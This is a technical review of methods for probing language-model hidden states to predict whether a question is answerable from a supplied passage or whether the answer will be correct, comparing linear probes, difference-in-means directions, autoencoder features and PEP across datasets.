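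Kazei guards against this with five-fold cross-validation, which divides the questions into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. In every round, the pipeline rescales each of the 2,048 numbers to a common spread, uses principal component analysis to find the 16 directions in which the hidden states vary most, and fits logistic regression to the 16 resulting values. The pipeline computes both the rescaling and the directions from only the four training parts. Including the fifth would leak information about the test questions into the probe, even without their labels. Kazei also repeated the analysis with between 4 and 64 directions to check that the results didn't depend on the choice of 16.

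Any other preparation of the hidden states should also be fitted on the training examples alone. This applies, for example, to removing the linear effect of prompt length, as *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation (2026)* does. For each number in the hidden state, this step fits a straight line against the number of prompt tokens and keeps what the line doesn't explain.

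Even with cross-validation, choosing the layer with the best score overstates that layer's accuracy. Suppose the probes at 29 layers all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher tests them on 549 questions, the number in one of Kazei's comparisons. The standard error of each score is about 1.7 percentage points. If the errors at different layers were independent, the best of the 29 scores would be around 83.5% by chance. Neighbouring layers make similar mistakes, so the real inflation is smaller.

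The solution is to choose the layer on one set of questions and report the score on another. Lavi and colleagues divided 4,000 examples per dataset into 1,200 for training, 800 for development and 2,000 for testing, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions in each set. With such a split, the researcher trains a probe at every layer on the training set, uses the development set to choose the layer, token position and threshold, and then runs the chosen probe once on the test set. All prompts that share a passage should go into the same set, because passages that appear in more than one set can inflate the probe's score.

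### Logistic regression

The weighted sum p = σ(w · h + b) needs values for w and b. Logistic regression chooses the values that minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + ‖w‖² / (2C),

where yᵢ is 1 if question i is unanswerable and 0 if it is answerable, and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The sum penalises confident mistakes. If a question is unanswerable, a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total and a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.30. The last term, called regularisation, keeps the weights small, which matters when there are more weights than examples. A smaller C makes this penalty stronger.

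Kazei and the PEP study both set the regularisation parameter C to 1. Heindrich and colleagues tried 26 regularisation settings between 0.0001 and 1 and chose one by five-fold cross-validation on 2,000 SQuAD questions. They then repeated the training on ten different samples, because small changes to the training set can considerably affect a probe's performance on unfamiliar data.

Slobodkin and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each dataset, using 800 for training and 200 for development. Lavi and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier as a baseline for their own method, using their combined 2,000 training and development examples.

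### The difference-in-means direction

Lavi and colleagues' method requires no optimisation to find its direction. Like the correctness probe that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built, it subtracts one class average from the other:

v = mean(h, unanswerable) − mean(h, answerable).

The vector v points from the typical answerable question to the typical unanswerable one. The score of a new question is its projection onto that direction,

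s = h · v / ‖v‖,

and the probe flags the question if s is above a threshold.

Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, and the answerable questions average (1, 0) while the unanswerable ones average (2, 2). The difference between these averages is v = (1, 2), with length √5 ≈ 2.24. A new question with the hidden state (1.8, 1.5) scores (1.8 × 1 + 1.5 × 2) / 2.24 ≈ 2.15. The class averages score about 0.45 and 2.68, so their midpoint is about 1.57. With the midpoint as the threshold, the probe flags the new question as unanswerable.

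The midpoint is a poor threshold if one class is much more spread out than the other. Lavi and colleagues instead use the threshold that comes closest to perfect on the development set, and they measure the distance as

√((1 − TPR)² + FPR²),

where TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of unanswerable questions flagged and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of answerable ones flagged. For example, a threshold that catches 80% of the unanswerable questions and wrongly flags 10% of the answerable ones is 0.22 away from the ideal. One that catches 90% but wrongly flags 25% is 0.27 away, so the rule prefers the first. The rule weighs the two rates equally, so a system in which a missed warning costs more than a false alarm needs a different one.

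Unlike logistic regression, difference-in-means ignores how much the hidden states vary within each class. In the two-number example, suppose that within each class the numbers vary normally and independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. The second number might vary more because it also tracks the length of the passage. The difference-in-means direction, (1, 2), still gives the noisy second number twice the weight of the first, and its AUROC is about 0.67. The best direction is (1, 0.125), which relies mainly on the first number and has an AUROC of about 0.79. With enough data, logistic regression would get close to this direction.

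That flexibility is a disadvantage if the pattern of variation is specific to the training dataset. Logistic regression may then give large weights to features that separate the classes only in that dataset. Lavi and colleagues found that the classifier did slightly better on the dataset its training data came from, but the difference-in-means direction usually did better on others.

### Choosing the layer and position by steering

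Lavi and colleagues compute v at every layer and template token, which yields many candidate directions. They steer the model by adding a candidate to the hidden state, and choose the one that most increases the model's tendency to abstain rather than the one that classifies best.

The prompt tells the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. Both models split that word into pieces, the first of which is "un". For each candidate, Lavi and colleagues run the model on the development questions, replace h with h + v at the candidate's layer and position, and record the probability p that the reply starts with "un". The candidate's steering score is the average, over K questions, of the log-odds of that token:

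ψ = (1/K) Σᵢ log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)).

A question scores 1.39 if steering results in a probability of 0.8, and −1.39 if it results in 0.2. The probe uses the direction, layer and token position of the candidate with the highest average score.

The score doesn't use the answerability labels of the development questions, so a direction that makes the model abstain on every question, including the answerable ones, gets an excellent score. Labels are used to compute v and then to choose the threshold. The procedure therefore selects directions for their influence on the reply, and any improvement in classification is a by-product. It also favours long vectors, because Lavi and colleagues add each v at its full length.

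A steering sweep takes much more compute than an accuracy sweep. With 32 layers, four template tokens and 800 development questions, it needs 102,400 runs, although each can stop at the first output token. An accuracy sweep needs one run per question, and all the fitting then uses saved vectors. Steering also requires a fixed word for abstention. If a model declines with "The passage doesn't mention this", the response is scored as an attempt to answer.

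Lavi and colleagues also tested whether one direction was enough. Adding the scores from the two best directions, taken from different layers and positions, raised the average F1 by only 0.6 points, or 0.2 points when they adjusted the threshold for each dataset.

### Single features from a sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. It first computes a long list of feature values, sets most of them to zero, and then tries to rebuild the original hidden state from the rest:

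f = g(A h + a), ĥ = B f + c.

Here, g sets every value below a learned cut-off to zero, and training adjusts A, a, B and c so that ĥ stays close to h while few features are active. Training doesn't specify what the features should represent, but researchers hope that individual features will correspond to recognisable concepts, possibly including whether a question has an answer.

Heindrich and colleagues used autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Gemma 2, each with about 131,000 features. They recorded every feature at the last prompt token for 2,000 SQuAD questions and used cross-validation to find the ones that best predicted answerability. They then fitted a separate probe to each of the best features, with only a slope and an intercept.

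However, searching for the best feature is a form of fitting. If all 131,000 features were useless, the best would still reach roughly 55% accuracy on 2,000 balanced questions by luck. The best features reached about 80% on SQuAD, far above that level but still below an ordinary linear probe.

Heindrich and colleagues found more relevant features when they read them before applying the cut-off, which sets many of them to zero, but this didn't change the overall results. A feature without the cut-off is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it is a linear probe whose weights were fixed before any answerability labels were used. This could make it less sensitive to quirks in the labelled data, but only if the search finds a feature for answerability in general. A feature that Heindrich and colleagues found on SQuAD often failed on other datasets, even when the autoencoder contained another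 feature that would have worked. Using up to five features together improved accuracy on SQuAD but was no better than the best single feature on other datasets.

### Small neural networks

A linear probe can't represent a rule such as "flag the question if exactly one of these two properties is present". A network with one hidden layer can. For a yes-or-no target, it computes

p = σ(u · max(0, W h + a) + b).

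Each row of W defines a hidden unit, which is a weighted sum of the hidden state. The maximum sets negative sums to zero, and u combines the rest. Dong and colleagues trained such networks with 1 to 1,024 hidden units. They used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% to choose the layer and the number of units, and 20% for testing, and averaged the results over three random starting points.

In Dong and colleagues' experiments, performance levelled off at about 8 units for predicting whether an answer would be correct, 16 for the length and structure of a reply, and 32 for its content. No task benefited from more than 128 units, and larger networks sometimes overfitted. The researchers didn't try to predict whether a question could be answered from the context. Correctness is the closest target they tested, and it needed the smallest networks.

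Seto's pre-generation auditor uses a network with about 2 million parameters. He also reports that a linear probe on the unchanged hidden states of Qwen3.5-9B reaches 99.5% accuracy at layers 14 to 17. If that figure holds, a network of that size could improve accuracy on that model by at most 0.5 percentage points.

### Prompt Embedding Probes

All the probes so far use the hidden state the model produces for the original prompt. To make that state easier to read, PEP (Mrykhin and Malykh's method) inserts M extra vectors, which don't correspond to any words, among the token embeddings at the model's input. Training adjusts these vectors together with a linear probe, while the model's weights stay fixed. With hidden states of d numbers, the method fits M × d + d + 1 values, which is 24,577 for five vectors and d = 4,096.

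Mrykhin and Malykh tested the method on three sizes of Qwen3 and three datasets: TriviaQA, the GSM8K arithmetic problems, and MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. The label was whether the model's answer was wrong. The prompts contained no source documents, so the results are about correctness, not grounding. The table compares the two kinds of probe when they read the model's activations after it has answered.

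| Model | Dataset | Linear probe, AUROC | PEP, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | TriviaQA | 0.766 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 0.821 | 0.879 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | MedQA | 0.514 | 0.519 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.762 | 0.856 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 0.776 | 0.839 |
| Qwen3-8B | MedQA | 0.700 | 0.734 |
| Qwen3-32B | TriviaQA | 0.755 | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-32B | GSM8K | 0.704 | 0.783 |
| Qwen3-32B | MedQA | 0.737 | 0.838 |

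PEP does better in every row, although the difference for the smallest model on MedQA could easily be chance. Even when PEP read the model's activations before the model answered, it beat the linear probe that read them afterwards in eight of the nine cases. On these datasets, the extra vectors therefore more than made up for what the probe lost by not seeing the answer.

But PEP's advantage over the linear probe largely disappeared on unfamiliar data. Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes for Gemma 3 12B on two of the datasets and tested them on the third. On TriviaQA, PEP scored 0.63 and the linear probe 0.55. On MedQA, both were close to guessing, at 0.53 and 0.51, and on GSM8K PEP did worse than the linear probe, at 0.52 against 0.57.

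Training also takes a lot of compute, because every adjustment to the inserted vectors requires another run through the whole language model. With five vectors, training took about 85 minutes on an H200 GPU for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, and about 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K. A linear probe needs only one run per prompt and can then train on the saved states. In six of the nine cases, the best place for the vectors was the start of the prompt, where they alter the hidden states of every token after them. To keep the reply unaffected, the model must then process the prompt twice, once with the vectors for the probe and once without them for the answer.

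The probe can read a different model from the one that answers. On TriviaQA, Mrykhin and Malykh tested detectors on answers from other models, and the detector built on Qwen3-32B was typically the best, whichever model had written the answer. Using a separate model could suit an answerability probe particularly well, because the probe's label doesn't depend on the answering model. It would also allow the method to be used with commercial models that don't expose their hidden states.

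### Seto's layer-change score

Seto proposes a score that has no weights. It measures how far the hidden state moves from each layer to the next and takes the average:

T = mean over layers of ‖hₙ₊₁ − hₙ‖.

If a token's hidden states at three successive layers are (0, 0), (3, 4) and (3, 5), the first step has length 5 and the second has length 1, so T, the average step length, is 3. The direction of the steps doesn't affect T. Using T still requires choosing a threshold and which layers to include.

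*The Thermodynamic Interpretability Breakthrough That Scales*, a Substack post by ameritusweb about a companion paper of Seto's, gives code for the calculation. The code adds up four steps starting at layer 16 of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It treats a total above 27.2 as a sign that the model is retrieving facts and a lower total as a sign that it is guessing. Seto reports 98.39% accuracy with "zero additional parameters", but the post shows that this figure comes from a model trained to produce the difference in totals. Before training, the totals for factual and speculative questions were about 3.5 apart. The training added a penalty whenever the total for a factual question did not exceed the total for a speculative question about the same context by at least 4. After six rounds of training, the gap was 13.62.

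The training used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through a relatively small set of added weights. The score itself needs no extra parameters, but it depends on this fine-tuning. Unlike the probes above, this method changes the model, which may also change its answers. The 98.39% doesn't show how well the score would work on a model without this fine-tuning.

The post interprets a larger change as the model "thinking" harder. A standard transformer performs the same operations at each layer however much the vector changes, so the score can't literally measure computational effort. It measures the size of an update, which could vary for many reasons unrelated to grounding.

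### How large the probe should be

The methods differ greatly in how many parameters they fit to the labelled data. The counts below are for hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the size in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Method | What the researcher fits |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4,097 values |
| Difference in means | Two class averages and a threshold |
| One sparse-autoencoder feature | Two values, after a search through about 131,000 features |
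| Network with 8 hidden units | 32,785 values |
| Network with 1,024 hidden units | 4,196,353 values |
| PEP with 5 inserted vectors | 24,577 values |
| Layer-change score | One threshold, plus fine-tuning of the model for Seto's 98.39% |

With 800 or 1,200 training examples, even logistic regression has more weights than examples and relies on regularisation. A network with 1,024 hidden units has thousands of weights for every example. A larger network could still be worthwhile if the hidden states represent grounding in a complicated, non-linear way. Slobodkin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and treat their linear results as a lower bound on what a probe could detect. But the experiments so far give little sign that more complex probes would detect much more. Adding a second direction barely improved Lavi and colleagues' results, and the networks that Dong and colleagues trained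 stopped improving at modest sizes.

A practical starting point is to fit logistic regression and a difference-in-means direction to the same saved states, at every layer from the middle onward, with 1,000 to 2,000 labelled prompts. Both take little time to fit once the states are on disk. If the two probes disagree sharply on a development set from a different source, more examples from varied sources are likely to help more than a larger probe. A small network is worth adding only if it beats both probes on that set and the original one.

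## How accurate the probes are on familiar and unfamiliar data

When the test questions come from the same dataset as its training examples, an answerability probe usually classifies between about 75% and 95% of them correctly. On other datasets, the same probe may do almost as well or barely better than guessing, depending largely on its decision threshold. A simple alternative to the probe is to tell the model that the passage may not contain the answer and see whether it declines to answer.

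### Telling the model that it may decline

Slobodkin and colleagues tested this alternative on the same questions as their probes, using a plain prompt and one with a hint about what to reply if the question had no answer. They counted each reply that declined to answer as flagging the question as unanswerable, then computed F1. The probe scores below come from the plain prompt, so they show what a classifier could detect when the model hadn't been told it could decline. The last row gives the F1 for flagging every question, calculated from the share of unanswerable questions in each test set.

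| Model | Dataset | Plain prompt | Prompt with hint | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xxl, 11B | SQuAD 2.0 | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 |
| Flan-T5-xxl, 11B | NQ | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 |
| Flan-T5-xxl, 11B | MuSiQue | 8.2 | 74.7 | 77.5 |
| Flan-UL2, 20B | SQuAD 2.0 | 46.3 | 92.3 | 90.4 |
| Flan-UL2, 20B | NQ | 13.8 | 83.9 | 87.3 |
| Flan-UL2, 20B | MuSiQue | 6.8 | 67.3 | 78.3 |
| OPT-IML, 30B | SQuAD 2.0 | 43.9 | 85.4 | 82.8 |
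| OPT-IML, 30B | NQ | 21.8 | 85.3 | 85.5 |
| OPT-IML, 30B | MuSiQue | 17.1 | 54.1 | 75.5 |
| Flag everything | SQuAD 2.0 / NQ / MuSiQue | 66.7 / 81.6 / 57.4 | | |

Adding the hint to the prompt removes most of the need for a probe. On SQuAD 2.0 the hint beats the probe for all three models, and on NQ the two are nearly level for two of the three. The probe is clearly better only on MuSiQue, where questions take several steps to answer, and its lead there is largest for OPT-IML, the model that the hint helped least. When the probe read OPT-IML's activations with the hint in the prompt, its F1 on MuSiQue rose to 84.9, about 31 points above the F1 obtained from the model declining to answer.

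Worked examples in the prompt didn't reliably help. With two examples, one of them unanswerable, Flan-T5-xxl scored about the same as with the hint alone, while OPT-IML fell from 54.1 to 27.5 on MuSiQue. Unlike a probe, which doesn't change the answers unless someone acts on its flags, the hint also worsened the models' answers to answerable questions. Their word-overlap score fell by 8.3 points on average, and the share of exact matches fell by 7.1 points.

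The F1 scores make NQ look easier than MuSiQue, mostly because 69% of the NQ test questions are unanswerable, compared with 40% for MuSiQue. If the Flan-T5-xxl probe was equally accurate on answerable and unanswerable questions, its F1 of 86.1 on NQ corresponds to about 82% accuracy, and its 77.5 on MuSiQue to about 81%.

Slobodkin and colleagues also tested each probe on the two datasets it hadn't been trained on. The scores dropped but stayed well above those of classifiers trained on the initial embeddings, which they took as a sign that the probes had found something more abstract than the quirks of one dataset. This is a weak test, because the embedding classifiers had F1 scores between 15 and 48, lower than flagging every question would get on any of the three datasets. A probe that flagged nearly every unfamiliar question would therefore also score higher than they did.

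### From one dataset to another

Lavi and colleagues tested transfer more thoroughly, across four datasets. They compared their difference-in-means direction with a logistic-regression classifier and with both kinds of prompt, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT. Both probes beat both prompts, including the one that told the model to reply "unanswerable". So the near tie between prompting and probing in the earlier study doesn't hold for every model.

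Within a dataset, the trained classifier has a higher macro-average F1 than the direction: 86.5 versus 83.7 for Llama, and 87.8 versus 82.4 for Gemma. On unseen datasets, the classifier's recall on unanswerable questions falls by 30.2% on average, while the direction's falls by only 7.4%.

That last comparison makes the direction look better than it is, because recall ignores false alarms. On Llama, the SQuAD direction catches 97.9% of the unanswerable questions in MuSiQue, but it also flags 83.6% of the answerable ones. Its recall there is higher than on SQuAD itself, but its accuracy is 57%. Without the MuSiQue tests, recall on unfamiliar datasets averages 63% for Llama and 73% for Gemma, compared with about 85% for both models when each direction is tested on its own dataset.

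Macro-average F1 also counts false alarms. By that measure, the direction beats the classifier on three of the four datasets, by 1.8 to 11.9 points depending on the dataset and model, but the classifier leads on MuSiQue by 8.4 to 12.2 points. The table gives the direction's macro-average F1 for every combination, calculated from the published class scores. Where there are two numbers, the first uses the threshold from the training dataset, and the second uses a threshold chosen on labelled questions from the test dataset's development set.

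| Model | Direction from | SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA | NQ | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | SQuAD 2.0 | 83 | 92 → 91 | 76 → 77 | 49 → 77 |
| Llama-3-8B | RepLiQA | 81 → 81 | 96 | 76 → 78 | 52 → 75 |
| Llama-3-8B | NQ | 80 → 80 | 91 → 91 | 79 | 57 → 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | MuSiQue | 51 → 83 | 65 → 91 | 57 → 77 | 77 |
| Gemma-3-12B | SQuAD 2.0 | 84 | 88 → 90 | 76 → 81 | 54 → 78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | RepLiQA | 79 → 79 | 89 | 75 → 78 | 51 → 71 |
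| Gemma-3-12B | NQ | 77 → 81 | 79 → 81 | 81 | 69 → 74 |
| Gemma-3-12B | MuSiQue | 67 → 73 | 78 → 86 | 79 → 79 | 76 |

Directions found on SQuAD, RepLiQA or NQ work well on the other two datasets, even without a new threshold. Llama's SQuAD direction does better on RepLiQA than on SQuAD itself, presumably because RepLiQA is easier. Nearly all the large failures involve MuSiQue. For Llama, a threshold from SQuAD flags almost everything in MuSiQue, while a threshold from MuSiQue flags too few questions in SQuAD, catching only 18.5% of the unanswerable ones and wrongly flagging 0.4% of the answerable ones.

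This pattern suggests that MuSiQue questions score higher on the direction whether or not they have an answer. One possible reason is that MuSiQue, unlike the other three datasets, requires the model to assemble the answer from several paragraphs. An answer that is hard to assemble may score like one that is partly missing. Lavi and colleagues don't test this explanation.

### Moving the threshold

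Choosing a new threshold for a new dataset recovers most of the lost score. According to Lavi and colleagues' summary, this recalibration raises the average score by 2.7 to 23.7 points, leaving it only 2.6% below that of a direction derived from the same dataset. This suggests that the original direction still ranks the new questions nearly as well, and that most of the drop came from using the old threshold.

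One entry in the published table contradicts that summary, but it looks like an error. On Llama, recalibration raises the NQ direction's score on MuSiQue only from 57 to 58, and the probe still flags 71% of the answerable questions. The recalibration rule picks the threshold closest to perfect performance, yet this result is no closer than tossing a coin for every question. The 23.7-point gain is also correct only if the entry is about 77, which would be in line with the other two directions tested on MuSiQue.

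It is less clear whether the direction transfers better than the classifier. After recalibration, the direction is significantly more accurate in 11 of 12 pairs of datasets on Llama and 10 of 12 on Gemma, but Lavi and colleagues did not recalibrate the classifier. With the original thresholds for both, the direction is significantly more accurate in 7 of 12 pairs on each model by one of their two tests, and in 6 on Llama and 7 on Gemma by the other. A shifted threshold could also explain much of the classifier's loss of accuracy. Reporting AUROC for both methods on each unfamiliar dataset would settle this.

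Some of the gap between the methods may also come from reading different layers. The direction comes from the middle of the model. Lavi and colleagues took the classifier from Slobodkin and colleagues, who read the last layer, and may have kept that layer for their own comparison.

Recalibration also needs labelled questions from the new source, and Lavi and colleagues used 800 per dataset. That many could instead be used to train a new probe, as Slobodkin and colleagues did. In Lavi and colleagues' results, a classifier trained on 2,000 examples from the target dataset does better than a recalibrated direction from a different dataset. Moving the threshold therefore makes sense mainly when labels are scarce. With 50 questions of each class, the error rates at a given threshold have a standard error of about six percentage points, which is small enough to notice that a probe is flagging 84%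 of the answerable questions.

An operator who knows roughly what share of the questions lack an answer in the context can set the threshold using only unlabelled questions. If the share is 10%, the operator sets the threshold so that the probe flags the highest-scoring 10%. This works only if the probe's ranking of questions transfers to the new data, and it fails without warning if the share changes, for example because somebody removed half the documents from the search index.

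### Questions that no document could answer

Lavi and colleagues then applied the same directions to two datasets where the problem isn't a missing fact. The first, SelfAware, has 3,369 questions. According to *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a forum post that uses the dataset, 2,338 are answerable and come from existing collections such as TriviaQA, and the other 1,031 are subjective, hypothetical, about the future, or otherwise beyond what a model could know. The second, CREPE, consists of questions from online forums, and some of the questions presuppose something false.

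| Direction from | SelfAware, old threshold | SelfAware, recalibrated | CREPE, old threshold | CREPE, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 56.7 | 74.5 | 46.0 | 61.9 |
| RepLiQA | 54.1 | 78.7 | 36.9 | 61.2 |
| NQ | 56.7 | 74.3 | 42.7 | 60.4 |
| MuSiQue | 46.0 | 71.3 | 35.6 | 59.1 |

If these F1 scores are macro-averages like the earlier ones, random guessing would score roughly 50, which would make the recalibrated results respectable on SelfAware and not much use on CREPE. With the old thresholds, the signal is too weak to act on for either dataset. Lavi and colleagues conclude that the directions extend beyond missing facts, which seems fair for SelfAware. However, the two classes in SelfAware come from different sources, so the questions may also differ in style.

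The poor result on CREPE makes sense because the model has to compare the question with what it knows about the world to notice a false presupposition, whereas the probe was trained on mismatches between a question and a passage. If a user asks why a company raised its prices when the supplied documents show that it cut them, a probe of this kind could miss the error.

### Yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities

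Heindrich and colleagues chose more varied test sets, and their transfer results on Gemma 2 are correspondingly less regular. At layer 31, the linear probes that they trained on SQuAD were right on 85% to 90% of new SQuAD questions, against about 80% for the best single autoencoder features. They then applied both, unchanged, to four other datasets:

| Dataset | What it contains | Result at layer 31 |
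|---|---|---|
| IDK, 484 examples | Short passages with questions in the style of SQuAD | A few of the best features match the linear probe |
| BoolQ, 2,000 examples | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | Poor |
| Equations, 2,000 examples | Sums in which one variable may have no value | The linear probe and several features do well |
| Celebrities, 600 examples | Questions about the age of a famous or an invented person | Poor for the linear probe, fairly good for a few features |

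The ranking of the datasets by accuracy is hard to predict. Equations look nothing like Wikipedia paragraphs, yet the probe does well on them at layer 31. It does considerably worse on them at layer 20. BoolQ looks much more like the training data, but the probe is less accurate on it. The result on the celebrity set is easier to explain, because its labels depend on the model's memory and not on the context.

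Accuracy mostly fell when the probes were trained on BoolQ instead and tested on the other datasets. Heindrich and colleagues point out that BoolQ's unanswerable cases all come from pairing a question with the passage of a similar question, so a probe trained on them learns from only one way for an answer to be missing. That is a reason to mix several kinds of unanswerable case in the training data, although they didn't test a mixture.

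A separate search on each dataset always found a feature with more than 80% accuracy, though not the one picked on SQuAD, so the failures don't mean that the model lacks the relevant information. Answerability may be a group of related properties inside the model, such as "the passage doesn't mention this" and "this variable has no value", rather than a single one, and a given training set may capture some of them better than others. Lavi and colleagues' results suggest that answerability is more unified, but all four of their main datasets pair passages with questions that ask for a fact.

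Rewording the instruction in five different ways made little difference to the SQuAD results, so a probe should still work after modest edits to a prompt template. Linear probes trained on different samples had very similar weights, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely, so a single good transfer result may be luck.

### Predicting whether the answer will be correct

Probes generally score lower when they have to predict whether the answer will be correct. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They report that activations at the first output token predict correctness with about 75% accuracy when the prompt contains the question but no passage.

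The probes are random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Each is trained on the hidden states of one layer, and the reported results are for the best layer. Over the six models, accuracy on TriviaQA averages 74%, compared with 63% for always guessing the more common outcome. The margin over that baseline varies a lot between models. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe gets 78% and the baseline 57%. For Gemma 2 9B, the probe gets 79%, but that model answers most trivia questions correctly, so the baseline is already 74%. AUROC is also higher for Qwen, at 0.77 compared with 0.62 for Gemma.

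Liu and colleagues got better results by reading the same activations with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer to get provisional next-token probabilities for that layer. They trained random forests on features from all layers together, such as how spread out those probabilities are, and got an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU. Asking the models to state their confidence was mostly much less informative.

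The paper's second experiment, on TriviaQA, was the first to supply context. The models received the right document, a copy in which another model had replaced the answer with a false one, or a document about something else. Llama 3 8B was 71% accurate without a document, 89% with the right one, and 36% with the falsified one. With an irrelevant document, which a failed search might return, its accuracy fell to 58%, lower than with no document.

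The next experiment tested whether internal values could be used to identify the better of two contexts for the same question. The first measure is how closely each output token's hidden state resembles the parts of the context that the model attends to most. The second is how much the feedforward blocks, the parts of each layer that are thought to hold much of the memorised knowledge, change the model's provisional predictions. The score is the first measure minus a scaled version of the second, averaged over the output. Across four models, the right document scored higher than the falsified one for 79% of questions on average, and higher than the irrelevant one for 84%.

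These percentages are not comparable to a probe's accuracy, because the score requires the finished answer and the test measures whether it identifies the better of two contexts. A probe in use reads a single prompt before the model answers. Only the comparison with irrelevant documents tests answerability, since a falsified document still answers the question. The models' own stated confidence was higher with the right document than with the falsified one only about 20% of the time. The scoring may partly explain this low figure, because it counts ties as failures, such as when a model gives 90 out of 100 to both contexts.

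Other results on correctness are in the same range or lower. On the medical questions in MedQA, *HARISSA* reports an AUROC of 0.63 before the answer and 0.83 after it. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the figures are 0.81 and 0.92. Much of the difficulty on BBH can be predicted from the question alone, since a classifier given only the text has an AUROC of 0.74. On MedQA that classifier gets 0.53, which is close to guessing.

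In a self-published study, Blaschuk (2026) predicts hallucination before generation in seven models, with AUROCs between 0.652 and 0.757. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC rises from 0.628 at the first layer to 0.757 at layer 26. Both values are uncertain by roughly 0.03 because the data for that model cover only 283 prompts, and 0.757 is the highest value among 32 layers.

*DRIFT* (2026) reports more optimistic results for a small probe on intermediate layers, used to decide whether to send a question to a stronger model. The probe has the best AUROC in 10 of 12 combinations of dataset and model family, up to 13 points ahead of earlier methods, and the paper claims it works on new datasets without retraining. The PEP probes did not transfer this way, and neither did the correctness probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia and tested on arithmetic.

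Correctness should be harder to predict than answerability because it also depends on what the model has retained from training, how reliably it reasons and, when it samples its replies, chance.

### Seto's near-perfect scores

Seto reports 99.5% accuracy for his linear probe on Qwen3.5-9B and 98.13% accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.9948, for the layer-change score on Qwen2.5-7B. Both are far above his other figures.

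The result on Qwen2.5-7B, like the 98.39% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, depends on fine-tuning that widens the gap between the two classes. Seto used the same settings for both models and reached a similar gap, 13.88 compared with 13.62. The score therefore shows that training can create a signal that a probe can read in two models of different sizes. His best ordinary network probe in that work had an accuracy of 91.15%. He also compares the AUROC of 0.9948 with 0.92 for earlier methods based on topological entropy, but the comparison means little unless both used the same questions, and he doesn't state in the abstract that they did.

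The 99.5% comes from a model without fine-tuning, so it belongs with the linear probe results above. But Seto's abstract doesn't give the dataset's size, describe the questions, or report a baseline or a test on other data. If there were 200 test questions, 99.5% would mean one error. All the figures are self-reported, and nobody appears to have replicated them independently.

Seto's 99.5% could still be right. On RepLiQA, Llama's direction was right 96.4% of the time, so very high scores are possible on a clean dataset. Too many labels in SQuAD and NQ are wrong for any probe to agree with 99.5% of them. For the figure to be right, Seto's questions must have cleaner labels, which is likely if he built the prompts by including or omitting a known fact. But prompts built that way can also differ in ways unrelated to grounding, such as length or wording, and a probe can reach 99.5% by detecting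 those differences. Without a transfer test, the score doesn't show whether the probe would work on a help desk's documents.

### Does reinforcement learning make grounding easier to read?

Seto compares five models (Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-J 6B, Mistral-7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3.5-9B) and argues that more capable models, especially those trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, represent grounding in earlier layers and separate the classes more cleanly. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good outputs instead of having it imitate given text. If he is right, this kind of oversight would get easier as models improve, contrary to what many people expect.

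Comparing five models can't establish this, because they differ in size, number of layers, training data, vocabulary and age. GPT-J dates from 2021 and never had instruction training, while Qwen3.5-9B is the largest and newest, and the only one that the abstract identifies as trained with reinforcement learning. If training method had no effect, Qwen3.5-9B would still come first by chance one time in five. A score of 99.5% also leaves almost no room for improvement, so the dataset can't show whether a more capable model would do better.

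Seto's own earlier experience also suggests the opposite. ameritusweb recounts that a classifier on unchanged activations was right more than 90% of the time on a model with 1.5 billion parameters but only 71% of the time on one with 12 billion, and calls this a "scaling curse". But the drop may have nothing to do with size. The Qwen2.5 family has no 12-billion-parameter version, so the larger model probably came from a different family.

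The other studies don't show a consistent trend. In Slobodkin and colleagues' results with the plain prompt, the largest model has the lowest probe score on all three datasets. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B are about equal in Lavi and colleagues' tests. Heindrich and colleagues' results give some support to Seto. They also tested the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and base models, which haven't had instruction training. The best autoencoder features in those models were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 80% in the larger instruction-tuned model. This comparison stays within one model family, but it uses autoencoder features rather than linear probes, so the autoencoders for those models may just be worse.

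A proper test would run the same prompts through versions of one model from several points in its training, immediately before and after reinforcement learning. The questions would have to be hard enough that no version gets near 100%. Repeating this for three or four model families would separate the effect of reinforcement learning from other differences between models.

### The results side by side

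The figures below use different measures and labels, so a higher number in one row than another doesn't mean the probe is better. "Familiar" means new questions from the training dataset.

| Source | Predicts | Models | Where it reads | Measure | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slobodkin and colleagues, linear probe | Unanswerable | 3 models, 11–30B | First generated token | F1 | 76–90 | Lower, still above the embedding baseline |
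| Lavi and colleagues, classifier | Unanswerable | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B | Hidden states, prompt with hint | Macro F1 | 87, 88 | Recall falls by 30.2% |
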